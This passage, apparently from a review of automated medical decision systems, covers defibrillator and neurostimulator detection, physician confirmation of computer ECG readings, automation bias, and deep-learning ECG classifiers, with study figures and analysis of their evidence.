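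The new settings left slower rhythms alone or gave them time to end without treatment, but they did not make the program better at identifying a rhythm. Appropriate treatments also became less frequent, and the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) infers that many slower ventricular tachycardias stop by themselves. Most of the treatment avoided was pacing, so these bursts of pacing may have done more harm than doctors had assumed.

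The College calls the mortality result hypothesis-generating. There were only 71 deaths, and inappropriate treatment was the trial's main outcome. The reduction in inappropriate treatment is much more certain. It came from a decision physicians make before the device acts, so physicians can greatly affect how a closed-loop device performs without reading any of its recordings in advance.

### A brain stimulator with a detector set by the physician

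In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the RNS System, a responsive neurostimulator from NeuroPace. It treats people whose seizures start in one or two known places in the brain and continue despite medication. A surgeon fits the device into the skull and places two leads, each with four electrodes, where the seizures begin.

The physician has to set the detector for each patient. The device stores short stretches of EEG, up to about 30 minutes in all, and the physician looks in them for the pattern that precedes that patient's seizures. As *A Review of Microelectronic Systems and Circuit Techniques for Electrical Neural Recording* describes, the device has three detection tools:

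- **Half-wave.** It measures the size and duration of half-waves, much as Gotman's program did in 1982.
- **Line length.** It adds up the changes between neighboring samples, Σ|x(n) − x(n − 1)|. The sum grows when the waves become larger or faster.
- **Area.** It adds up the size of the signal, Σ|x(n)|, regardless of how fast the waves are.

The physician chooses a tool and a threshold. For example, if seizures begin with small, very fast waves, line length may pick them up while the area barely changes. At later visits, the physician can review new recordings and adjust the detector and the stimulation.

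When the signal meets the criteria, the device delivers a burst of current, typically at 100 to 200 pulses a second for 100 to 200 milliseconds, or 10 to 40 pulses per burst. The current is 1.5 to 3 milliamperes, far less than in a defibrillator shock.

In the pivotal trial, surgeons implanted the device in 191 adults. For 12 weeks, 97 received stimulation and 94 did not, and the patients did not know their group. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation*, a review of randomized trials, reports that seizure frequency fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% with the sham treatment. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.012, according to *Neuromodulation in Drug Resistant Epilepsy*), but the proportion of patients whose seizures fell by at least half did not differ between the groups.

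Again, this tests the stimulation more than the reading. A trial could isolate the detector by giving a second group the same number of bursts at random times. This comparison matters more because of how physicians now use the device. *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, a 2026 review, explains that physicians first set the device to respond to seizures and stop them from spreading. More recently, they have generally set it to respond to abnormal fast activity between seizures, so that it stimulates often over the long term. The review suggests that the effect may resemble that of deep brain stimulation, which typically follows a fixed rhythm and needs no detector.

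The long-term results are better than those of the blinded period. The median reduction in seizures was 44% after one year, 53% after two and 75% after nine, according to *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control*. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* gives newer figures from ordinary practice, with reductions of 67% after one year and 82% after three or more. Interim results from a study the Food and Drug Administration required showed a 68% reduction after one year.

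None of these later studies had a sham group. Patients may also have changed their medication, and those who did badly may have dropped out. Since seizures fell by 17.3% within weeks in the earlier trial's sham group, some of the long-term reduction was probably not caused by the stimulation. The reduction may still be real and worthwhile for the patient, but it is weak evidence that the detector works well.

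### Narrow questions, fatal delays and absent readers

One argument for letting these devices act alone is that their task is narrow, delay is fatal, and no human reader is present. All three conditions apply to a cardiac arrest at home, where about 80% of arrests outside hospital occur. In the public-access trial, only one patient in each group survived an arrest in a residential complex, but the volunteers there had to come from elsewhere in the building. An AED in the patient's own home should avoid that delay.

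Bardy, Lee and colleagues, in *Home use of automated external defibrillators for sudden cardiac arrest*, tested home AEDs with 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack in the front wall of the heart but did not qualify for an implanted defibrillator. A companion in each home learned to call for help and perform CPR, and half of the homes also received an AED. After a median of about three years, 222 of 3,495 people in the AED group had died (6.4%), compared with 228 of 3,506 in the group without AEDs (6.5%).

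Inaccurate readings do not explain this result. Companions used the AED on 32 patients, 14 of whom received an appropriate shock, and no inappropriate shocks were documented. Four of the 14 survived, which changes mortality among 3,495 people by only about 0.1 percentage point. The NIH press release *Automated External Defibrillators and CPR Are Equally Helpful for Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (2008) described the home devices as effective for certain types of cardiac arrest but underused.

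More frequent use of the AEDs could have lowered mortality only modestly. Of the 450 deaths in the trial, 160 came from a sudden fast heart rhythm. Of those arrests, 117 happened at home, and someone witnessed only 58 of these. If the witnessed arrests were evenly divided between the two groups, about 29 occurred in the AED group, and saving every one of those patients would have reduced mortality there from 6.4% to about 5.5%. The trial's confidence interval ranged from a 19% lower risk of death to a 17% higher one, so it did not rule out a small benefit.

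An AED therefore has to read the ECG by itself, but owning one does not guarantee that it will save lives. Somebody must also see the arrest, fetch the device and attach it. An implanted defibrillator avoids this difficulty because it is always connected. Nursing homes may also avoid it because staff are there to respond. Nishiyama, Shimamoto and colleagues, in *Initial shockable rhythm detection among patients with out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found a shockable rhythm in more than a third of arrests in Japanese nursing homes, and 97% of those patients received an AED shock. The researchers recommend further research on AEDs at home.

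Trained hospital staff can read the heart rhythm themselves and use a manual defibrillator, so automated and human reading can be compared in hospitals. Paul Chan and colleagues reported in 2010 on 11,695 cardiac arrests in American hospitals. Survival was 16.3% when staff used an AED and 19.3% when they did not. The difference was mainly among patients whose rhythm a shock could not help, for whom the pause for analysis interrupted CPR without benefit. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the patients may have contributed.

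A device connected before the arrest might do better in hospital. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* (Ali, Bloom and colleagues, 2008) describes the design of a randomized trial of such a device, which monitors patients through chest pads and delivers a shock within seconds, without waiting for the resuscitation team.

The claim that delay is fatal holds for ventricular fibrillation, but in MADIT-RIT, waiting 60 seconds before treating heart rates of 170 to 199 beats a minute spared many patients unnecessary treatment without any sign of more deaths. The responsive neurostimulator fits the argument least well, because its detector needs individual adjustment and most seizures are not fatal within minutes. It can act alone mainly because an unnecessary burst of stimulation does little harm and no clinician could review so many detections as they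 occur.

If treatment can wait a minute, the patient may be able to take part in the decision. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes a mobile application, so far only a concept, through which the patient could confirm whether treatment is needed. Someone who feels well during a fast rhythm could postpone the shock, but the device would still have to treat a patient who had lost consciousness.

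## What physician confirmation of computer ECG reports catches and misses

By 2009 the professional societies required a qualified reader to review every computer-read ECG. A hospital that stores both the computer's draft and the signed report can see what that review changes. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions of 159,630 ECGs that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles recorded between 2011 and 2023. GE's 12SL program wrote all the drafts, and physicians changed 31.3% of them.

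### What counts as a change

A report counted as modified if the physician changed its text in any way. Deleting a false diagnosis of a heart attack and rewording a harmless remark about a T wave counted equally, so the 31.3% modification rate is not an error rate.

To find out what the physicians had changed, the researchers searched both versions for 69 terms. These were the most frequent additions and deletions:

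| Most often added | Reports | Most often deleted | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged QT interval | 2,565 | Inferior infarct | 1,925 |
| Electronic ventricular pacemaker | 1,826 | Anterior infarct | 1,371 |
| Sinus rhythm | 1,619 | Sinus rhythm | 1,245 |

The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a long one can precede a dangerous rhythm. An infarct is damage from a heart attack. The infarcts discussed here are in the heart's lower or front wall. Sinus rhythm is the heart's normal rhythm.

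In the 49,889 reports that physicians modified, they deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the drafts that contained it. The share across all drafts with those words is lower, because this figure excludes the ones that physicians signed unchanged.

Physicians made 7,290 deletions and only 869 additions across all terms related to poor blood supply to the heart, including infarcts. A likely reason, given by Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021) in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, is that developers may set broad criteria for serious conditions because they fear missing one. In one of their examples, the computer read a healthy 37-year-old man's ECG from an employment check-up as an acute heart attack.

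The modification rate at Cedars-Sinai fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues think the fall may reflect improvements in the program, but such improvements can't be the whole explanation. The rate fell from 47.6% in 2015–16 to 21.7% in 2019–20, even though the same version of the program read most of the ECGs in both periods.

The rate of changes probably also depended on which physicians read the ECGs. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of drafts, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. Half of the sample came from eight physicians, and the researchers excluded those who changed nearly every report. A hospital's rate could therefore drop sharply because different physicians were signing the reports.

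Even an exact count of changes would not reveal how often the program was wrong. Suppose a share e of the drafts contains an error, physicians change a share c of those, and they also reword a share r of the correct drafts. Then

share changed = e × c + (1 − e) × r

If physicians change 90% of the wrong drafts and reword 20% of the correct ones, a modification rate of 31.3% means about 16% of the drafts were wrong. If they change 55% of the wrong drafts and reword 5% of the correct ones, about 53% were wrong. The stored reports fit both cases equally well.

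To measure the program's errors, someone has to read the tracings without seeing the computer's reading. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025), two cardiologists in Poland did this for 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints and judged about 39% of the computer's readings wrong. Katoh and colleagues report inappropriate readings in only 1,108 of 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups, or 2.2%. The two studies used different programs and tested different groups of people. Most people at a check-up have a normal heart, and a program has few chances to misread a normal tracing. The Japanese readers in Katoh's study were also reviewing the computer's reading, so they may have let some errors pass.

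### False atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is a good test of physician confirmation because a false computer diagnosis can lead directly to unnecessary drug treatment. Patients with the condition often take anticoagulants, which prevent strokes by reducing clotting but also cause bleeding. A patient who doesn't have the condition risks bleeding without any benefit.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covered every ECG recorded over about six months at the 31 primary care centers of a Swedish region. The computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, or the related and more regular atrial flutter, in 988 adults. Experts reread those tracings and found that 89 of the patients (9%) had neither. The program was wrong in 7% of its diagnoses of fibrillation and 34% of its diagnoses of flutter.

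The patients' records contained the primary care physician's reading of the ECG in 77 of the 89 cases. The physician had corrected the computer's mistake in 41 of these and accepted it in 36. Twelve patients started an anticoagulant they did not need.

Before physician review, 899 of 988 diagnoses were correct, a positive predictive value of 91%. If the physicians rejected none of the correct ones, 36 false diagnoses remained after review, plus up to 12 more among patients with no recorded reading, and the positive predictive value rose to 95% or 96%. Physician review therefore removed about half of the errors, which is useful but far less protection than the word "confirmation" suggests.

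Many of the mistakes were hard to spot. In about half of the cases, premature beats had made a normal rhythm irregular, and the P waves that would have shown it was normal were sometimes tiny. The patient's complaint didn't help much either. About half of the patients had come for a routine visit, such as for high blood pressure, and only 3% had come for palpitations.

In all nine cases where the primary care physician consulted a cardiologist, the patient got the right diagnosis. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, physicians reading alone corrected 32 of 68. However, physicians presumably asked for help when they already had doubts, so a cardiologist might not have done as well on the cases nobody questioned.

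None of the 12 patients had a recorded major bleed, but this is little reassurance. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients treated for a year, so 12 patients would be expected to have only about 0.3 to 0.5 a year in total. Five of the 12 later received the correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service.

That service sees every patient who starts an anticoagulant, so Lindow and colleagues suggest that skilled readers there recheck the ECG. The most expert check would then come just before a mistake could do harm, and the experts would read far fewer tracings than if they confirmed every ECG.

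Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, had earlier examined the same problem in a hospital, with a different program. Their physicians corrected more of the mistakes, yet more patients received the wrong treatment:

| | Lindow and colleagues | Bogun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a computer diagnosis | 988 | 1,085 |
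| Patients with a false diagnosis | 89 (9%) | 382 (35%) |
| False diagnoses the physician left uncorrected | 36 of 77 (47%) | 92 of 382 (24%) |
| Patients wrongly treated | 12 | 39 |
| Wrongly treated per 1,000 with a computer diagnosis | 12 | 36 |

The hospital's physicians started with four times as many false diagnoses. Part of this gap arises because Bogun's group included every ECG, about two per patient, and each extra recording gave a patient another chance of a false result. Counted by ECG, the program's error rate was 19%. Even so, the comparison suggests that a careful reader can't fully make up for a poor program.

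The 39 patients in Bogun's hospital received anticoagulants or drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. A final diagnosis of paroxysmal (intermittent) atrial fibrillation was given to 43. That diagnosis is especially hard to remove because a later normal ECG doesn't contradict it.

In a third study, *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread 10,279 hospital ECGs. According to Lindow and colleagues, the treating physicians had corrected 85% of the false diagnoses. The correction rate was therefore about half in primary care, compared with 76% and 85% in hospitals. Lindow's group does not blame the primary care physicians, arguing that they need to know too much else to be expected to be experts in reading ECGs.

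### Readers given right, wrong or no advice

A physician who leaves a computer's error uncorrected may have trusted the computer, or might have made the same mistake alone. Experiments can separate these explanations by showing physicians the same tracing with and without the computer's answer.

Tsai and colleagues did this in 2003 with 30 residents in internal medicine and 23 ECGs. They divided the tracings into two equally difficult sets. One group of residents read the first set with the computer's interpretation and the second without it, and the other group did the reverse. Lindow and colleagues report the share of readings that were correct:

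| | With the computer's reading | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| When the computer was right | 68% | 53% |
| When the computer was wrong | 48% | 57% |

A correct computer reading raised residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 9. At these rates, the advice improves average accuracy if the computer is right more than 37.5% of the time, because 15 × 0.375 = 9 × 0.625. With a program that is right on 90% of tracings, residents would read 66% of them correctly with its help and 53% without it, which is a strong argument for keeping the printout. But this average counts all mistakes equally, and a program that helps with many trivial findings could still do harm if it misleads readers about a few heart attacks.

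In an experiment by Hillson and colleagues, also described by Lindow's group, primary care physicians read ECGs in simulated cases. The computer's report made them more accurate and cut their reading time by 25%. But the report gave the wrong rhythm for two of the ECGs, and only 24% of the physicians corrected one error and 10% the other.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments. Thirty junior doctors in the Czech city of Brno, half of them training in cardiology, each read the same 100 ECGs three times, for 9,000 readings in total. In the first round they received no advice, and in the second they received a single suggested diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs. In the third they had to choose among four suggestions, one of which was correct. The rounds were four weeks apart, and half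 of the doctors did the first two in reverse order so that practice would not distort the comparison.

When given a single suggestion, the trainee cardiologists accepted 30.7% of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors accepted 42.3%. This difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.13), so the experiment only weakly supports the common view that specialists are better at resisting bad advice. Both groups did worse with wrong advice than with none, so the advice caused some of their errors. When the suggestion was correct, the two groups were about equally accurate.

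EMOttawa Blog's *Computer based ECG interpretation* (2021), written for emergency physicians, describes a trend across several small studies in which the computer helps experienced readers but can mislead novices. This seems likely, since a reader has to know what fibrillation looks like to recognize that the computer is wrong about it.

Half of Novotny's single suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than on most wards, so the effect on a ward could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because a doctor who has seen the printout be right fifty times in a row has good reason to trust it the next time. It could be smaller because ward doctors have information about the patient that might make them suspect a wrong suggestion, which the Brno doctors did not have.

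Doctors had 4.43 times the odds of reading an ECG correctly when they chose among four suggested diagnoses as when they had no advice. Novotny and colleagues recommend that machines print several diagnoses, because a single one fixes the reader's attention. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the correct answer was always among the four and the doctors had only to recognize it, whereas a real program would sometimes print four wrong diagnoses. The round with four suggestions also always came last.

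The doctors' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The trainee cardiologists were more confident than the others even when they made errors that could have led to a missed emergency or a needless treatment. A hospital that asks physicians to get a second opinion only when they feel unsure would therefore miss many of the errors.

Wrong advice can also affect treatment without showing in the signed report. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave more than a hundred residents the same ECG and short case history, with an erroneous computer interpretation on some of the copies. Both groups read the tracing about the same way, but 30% of the residents who had the wrong interpretation recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The experiment used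 only one ECG, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But if the effect occurs at all, studies that count corrected and uncorrected reports underestimate the harm.

Doctors say they hardly trust computer ECG programs. In the interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians called the computer's readings "wildly inaccurate" and recalled teachers who had told them to ignore the printout. One described staring at a tracing that the computer had marked as a heart attack and being unable to find it. Doctors who distrust the computer in general still follow it in individual cases, perhaps because a printed diagnosis is hard to ignore when a mistake could kill the patient.

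### ECGs the computer calls normal

In an emergency department, a technician often records an ECG soon after the patient arrives and takes it straight to a physician, who is usually busy with another patient. If the computer's "normal" readings were reliable enough, the physician could read those tracings later. The federal agency that reviewed computer readings in 1972 accepted a similar exception, but only for screening large populations.

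Kraik and colleagues conclude that someone has to verify the automatic reading of every ECG, rejecting the view that physicians need to read only those a device calls abnormal. Smulyan agrees, although he says the programs read most normal ECGs accurately. Corabian's review left the question open for healthy adults. Emergency patients are a harder case because they have symptoms.

The dispute depends on how often ECGs that the computer reads as normal show something urgent, and general error rates don't measure that. In Kraik's study, cardiologists found that the computer had missed an abnormality in 112 of 526 ECGs. But a report that misses one abnormality may list another, in which case it doesn't label the ECG normal and the physician is called anyway.

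Physicians also miss abnormalities on ECGs they consider normal. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* (Perrichot, Vaittinada Ayar and colleagues, 2023) compared senior emergency physicians' readings of 905 ECGs in and near Paris with cardiologists' later, independent readings. An ECG expert settled disagreements. The emergency physicians called 434 of the ECGs normal, but the cardiologists and the expert judged 3 of these urgent and found a significant abnormality in 19 more. To match the physicians on urgent findings, a program would have to miss them in no more than about 0.7% of the ECGs it called normal.

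In the same study, physicians recognized 41 of the 49 urgent ECGs (84%) as urgent. At that rate, if one in 200 computer-normal tracings is urgent, a department would have to interrupt a physician about 240 times to catch one. If one in 2,000 is urgent, it would take about 2,400 interruptions. The real numbers are probably higher, because a physician who sees "normal" at the top of the page is less likely to find a subtle problem.

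Whether 240 interruptions are justified depends on what the physician catches and on what happens to the other patients meanwhile. Many departments would accept that many interruptions to catch a blocked artery that a surgeon or cardiologist could open within the hour, but not for a fast pulse that the nurse has already noticed.

Small studies can't establish how often computer-normal ECGs contain urgent findings, because such cases are so rare. If experts reread 200 computer-normal ECGs and find nothing urgent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. (After zero events in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ n.) To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 computer-normal ECGs with no urgent findings.

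Programs diagnose a heart attack by fixed criteria, and some patients with a blocked artery fall just short of them. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues, 2021) mentions patients who didn't meet the usual criteria but needed the artery opened. An experienced physician who knows that the patient is sweating and in pain may recognize such a case, but has no chance to do so while the tracing sits in a tray for an hour because the computer called it normal.

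### Calling the heart-attack team from the ambulance

The preferred treatment for a heart attack with a raised ST segment is to open the blocked artery with a catheter. A hospital team can prepare while the patient is on the way if someone reads the ambulance's ECG correctly and calls ahead.

Paramedics are not reliable enough to interpret ECGs alone. Iftikhar and colleagues cite a test in which paramedics recognized only normal ECGs and heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart. The ambulance's ECG machine, however, prints a reading within moments. If the team is called based on that printout, the reading is autonomous.

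The same paper reports a study of 200 ambulance ECGs, 100 from patients with this kind of heart attack and 100 from patients without it. The rule-based program identified 58 of the 100 heart attacks (58% sensitivity) and raised no false alarms among the other 100 ECGs (100% specificity).

The specificity of 100% was measured in a comparison group of only 100 patients, so the true figure could be as low as 96%. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 ambulance ECGs show such a heart attack. The program detects 290 and misses 210. At a specificity of 100%, it would never send a team out for a false alarm. At 96%, it would also raise 380 false alarms, and only 43% of its alarms would be right.

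The most common reports for the missed heart attacks were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". Neither means that the patient is well. The first is a reason to fix the electrodes and record again, as many ambulance services already do when the first tracing is unclear. A sensible rule might therefore let the crew call the team at once when the program reports a heart attack, which is its most reliable finding, and send every other tracing from a patient with suspicious symptoms to a human reader.

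Error rates vary by program. In the studies that Kraik and colleagues review, the rate of false heart-attack readings ranged from 0% to 42%, and the rate of missed heart attacks from 22% to 42%. The programs were mostly older and rule-based, not the neural networks that hospitals have since tested in trials.

Iftikhar's group also examined a service at Altnagelvin Hospital in Northern Ireland, where a specially trained nurse reviewed cases after the computer and before the team. Paramedics who suspected a heart attack called the nurse, who took down the details and gave her own reading. Among 1,464 patients whom the hospital declined for the catheter procedure between 2015 and 2017, the computer had suggested a heart attack in 49.3% and the nurse in 43.3%.

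The two agreed on 54.1% of the patients, barely more than the 50% or so expected if each had suggested heart attacks just as often but at random. According to the paper, none of the declined patients had the kind of heart attack that needs the procedure. If the hospital had sent for the team whenever the computer suggested a heart attack, it would have done so unnecessarily for 722 patients.

This can be reconciled with a specificity of 100% because the patients were very different. Paramedics already suspected heart attacks in these patients, in some cases perhaps because of the computer's printout, and the researchers also counted vaguer statements such as "inferior infarct". They left out the patients whom the hospital accepted, among whom the nurse and the computer must have agreed more often. The study therefore shows which patients the human check turned away, but not whether the computer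 would have found heart attacks that the paramedics overlooked.

The nurses suggested a heart attack in 53% of these patients between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 41% in the daytime, while the computer's rate barely changed. Tiredness may have made the nurses more cautious, but patients who call an ambulance at night may also differ from those who call during the day.

### The error rate without confirmation

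The Swedish figures allow only an uncertain estimate of what confirmation achieved. Of the 36 patients whose false diagnosis stood, 12 went on to take an anticoagulant. At that rate, about 14 of the 41 patients whose diagnosis the physician corrected would also have taken the drug if it had not been corrected. But the two groups may have differed, because physicians may have looked harder at the tracing when they were about to prescribe something. They might also have checked tracings more or less often if they had no duty to do so.

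The study also can't show how many patients had atrial fibrillation that the computer missed, because the researchers retrieved only the ECGs on which the computer reported it. About 12,000 other patients had an ECG in the same months, and nobody reread theirs. If the program overlooked the condition in 1% of them, about 120 people went without a diagnosis, more than the 89 who received a false one, and some would have been at risk of a stroke.

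Katoh and colleagues examined 272 consecutive misreadings from a cardiology clinic, and 51 of them were overlooked atrial fibrillation. When a 71-year-old man was examined at a local check-up, the computer reported a harmless irregularity, and his next appointment was set for a year later. Physicians can also cross out a correct computer diagnosis. Lindow's group did not look for this because it read only the records of patients whose computer diagnosis was false.

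Disagreement among experts also makes these results harder to interpret, as it did in earlier studies. In Perrichot's study, the emergency physicians and the cardiologists disagreed on 296 of the 905 ECGs. The expert agreed with the cardiologists on 150 of these, with the emergency physicians on 81 and with neither on 65.

A randomized trial could provide stronger evidence. Some clinics would release the computer's reading immediately, without physician confirmation, while others continued as before, and researchers would count strokes, bleeds and missed heart attacks in both groups. Professional societies require physician confirmation, which makes such a trial hard to justify to an ethics committee, although the requirement is not based on such a trial. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of the evidence on who should read ECGs, noted that most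 standards in the field came from expert consensus rather than from trials that followed patients.

It would be cheaper to have experts reread a random sample of all ECGs, including those called normal and those signed unchanged, without seeing the computer's draft or the signed report. Comparing their readings with the draft would give the computer's error rate, and comparing them with the signed report would show how many of those errors the physician had corrected. Kraik's cardiologists made the first comparison, and a hospital like Cedars-Sinai, which already stores both versions, could make the second.

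## Deep learning and new proposals to read ECGs without human review, 2017–2026

In 2017 researchers at Stanford University and iRhythm, a company that makes a wearable heart monitor, announced a neural network that they said read heart rhythms better than cardiologists. They developed it using 64,121 recordings from 29,163 patients, while one of the most popular earlier collections came from only 47 patients (Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues, 2017, *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*). Claims like this revived the question of whether a human has to check every reading. Federal reviewers had decided in 1972 that one did, at least for hospitals.

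### Learning from the raw signal

Conventional programs work in steps, and many earlier neural networks performed only one of them, such as the final classification. The Stanford network had no separate measuring step. Its input was 30 seconds of voltages from a single lead, sampled 200 times a second (6,000 numbers in all), and its output was a rhythm label for about every 1.3 seconds of the recording.

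Its basic tool is a filter, a short row of weights that slides along the signal. At each position n, the network multiplies the weights by the voltages beneath them and adds up the results:

y(n) = w₁x(n) + w₂x(n + 1) + … + w₁₆x(n + 15)

The sum is large where the signal resembles the pattern of weights. Sixteen samples cover about 80 milliseconds, roughly the width of a normal QRS complex. The second derivative that EEG developers used to measure how sharp a spike is is also a filter. A programmer chose its three weights (1, −2 and 1), whereas training sets the weights in a neural network.

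The Stanford network had 33 layers of such filters, each working on the output of the layer before. It halved the number of samples eight times, so that later filters of the same length covered a longer stretch of the recording. Early filters might respond to the steep edge of a QRS complex and later ones to several irregular beats in a row, though no programmer specified these patterns. A final layer gave a probability for each of 14 classes: 12 abnormal rhythms, normal rhythm and noise.

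During training, the penalty for each stretch was −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the labeled rhythm. For a stretch labeled atrial fibrillation, the penalty was about 0.1 if the network gave that rhythm a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Training adjusted all the weights to lower the average penalty.

Self-supervised methods have since reduced the number of labeled examples a network needs to learn a diagnosis. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, describe one that hides part of an unlabeled ECG and trains the network to fill it in. But they warn of "catastrophic performance drops" at hospitals that use different ECG machines, unless developers standardize the signals first.

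### The cardiologist-level claims

The Stanford group tested its network on 336 recordings that committees of three cardiologists had labeled by consensus. Six other cardiologists read each recording alone. The group compared them with the network by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV)

The network scored 0.809 and the average cardiologist 0.751. *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms* (Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with a larger training set and 328 test recordings, and the network scored 0.837 and the average cardiologist 0.780. At a specificity of 94.1%, the network's sensitivity for atrial fibrillation and flutter was 86.1%, compared with 71.0% for the average cardiologist.

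The cardiologists worked under unusual conditions, reading 30 seconds from one lead with little context. They agreed with one another only 72.8% of the time, so the reference standard was also uncertain. On ventricular tachycardia, the network had a lower F1 score than the cardiologists (0.681 against 0.769) because it reported the rhythm too often. Hannun's group reexamined those errors and argued that the heart rate made the network's answer reasonable in seven recordings. Counting these as correct raised the network's score to 0.82. The group appears not to have reexamined the cardiologists' errors in the same way.

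A high score on 30-second strips also doesn't guarantee few false alarms on long recordings. Two weeks contain 40,320 such strips, so a network that correctly labels 99.9% of normal strips as normal would still raise about 40 false alarms in a healthy person. Hannun and colleagues acknowledged this problem and expected expert confirmation to remain appropriate in many settings.

A year later, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) applied deep learning to the 12-lead ECG in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, using more than 2.3 million ECGs from a telehealth service in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Their network detected six abnormalities at least as well as residents and medical students did, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. People often cite this work alongside Hannun's, but it did not compare the network with cardiologists,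 who supplied the reference standard. Only 13 of the 827 test ECGs showed atrial fibrillation, and the network detected 10 of them.

Most of the network's mistakes involved borderline measurements. For example, it reported a slow heart rate when the rate was slightly above the cutoff of 50 beats a minute. A rule-based program that has counted the beats correctly cannot make this mistake. Ribeiro's group did not test the network on heart attacks or enlarged ventricles, and concluded that specialists would still have to read complex ECGs. The Brazilian service has kept cardiologists to report ECGs, with at least two on every shift since 2018, according to *Tele-Electrocardiography and Mortality*.

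Later comparisons also favored the networks, though sometimes only narrowly. *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics* cites a 2020 test in which a network diagnosed 658 of 828 ECGs correctly and got about one in five wrong, while physicians with more than 12 years' experience averaged 621 correct.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, collected a dozen comparisons. For heart attacks with a raised ST segment, the network had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 94.6%, compared with 83.1% and 86.2% for physicians. But they caution that the test sets contained unusually many sick patients and may not reflect ordinary practice. This bias can make results look either better or worse. In the heart-attack test, nearly half of the comparison patients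 had a different kind of heart attack, which made them harder to distinguish from the raised-ST cases than most people with chest pain would be.

Networks have also been more sensitive than older programs to heart attacks that barely change the ECG, which affects whether physicians can postpone reading ECGs that the computer calls normal. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* examined 42 patients with a proven blocked or nearly blocked artery, each of whom had at least one ECG that a conventional program had called normal. That program called the first ECG normal in 88% of these patients, while a newer network recognized the heart attack from that ECG in 81%.

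The researchers chose these patients because they had heart attacks, so the study does not measure how often the network raises false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 ECGs that the computer labeled normal came from patients with a blocked artery, the network would catch about 8. If it also flagged 2% of the rest, a physician would have about 208 tracings to read instead of 10,000, but two heart attacks would be missed.

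Some clinics already use software labels to triage ECGs. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ECG in a Hub-and-Spoke Network in India* reports 45,488 ECGs from such clinics, of which the software labeled 50.5% normal and 6.6% critical. Results took an average of 2.9 minutes for critical ECGs and 5.6 minutes for normal ones. If a clinic sends a patient home on a "normal" label before a doctor has looked at the tracing, the reading is autonomous. One serious miss per 1,000 normal labels would affect about 23 of these patients.

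### Errors learned from the labels

Hannun's group found that the network tended to make the same mistakes as individual cardiologists, such as confusing atrial fibrillation with other fast rhythms from the atria. Technicians had labeled the training recordings, so the network did not learn these mistakes directly from cardiologists. The technicians may have shared the cardiologists' habits, or 30 seconds from one lead may not have been enough to tell the rhythms apart.

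The Glasgow history of ECG programs argues that a network trained on cardiologists' readings cannot inherently improve on them. Whether it can depends on whether the cardiologists make the same errors. If three cardiologists each label 80% of recordings correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. A network trained on many readers' labels can benefit in a similar way, because one reader's random slips don't form a pattern it can learn. But if every reader mistakes the same harmless variant for a heart attack, the network will learn that mistake.

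Ribeiro's labels had several sources of error. His group took diagnoses from cardiologists' written reports and compared them with the output of Glasgow, a conventional rule-based program. The group accepted an abnormality when both reported it and used a normal label when neither reported one. Any abnormality that both missed was therefore labeled normal in the training data. Medical students, supervised by a cardiologist, reviewed 34,512 ECGs that the group could not label with these rules.

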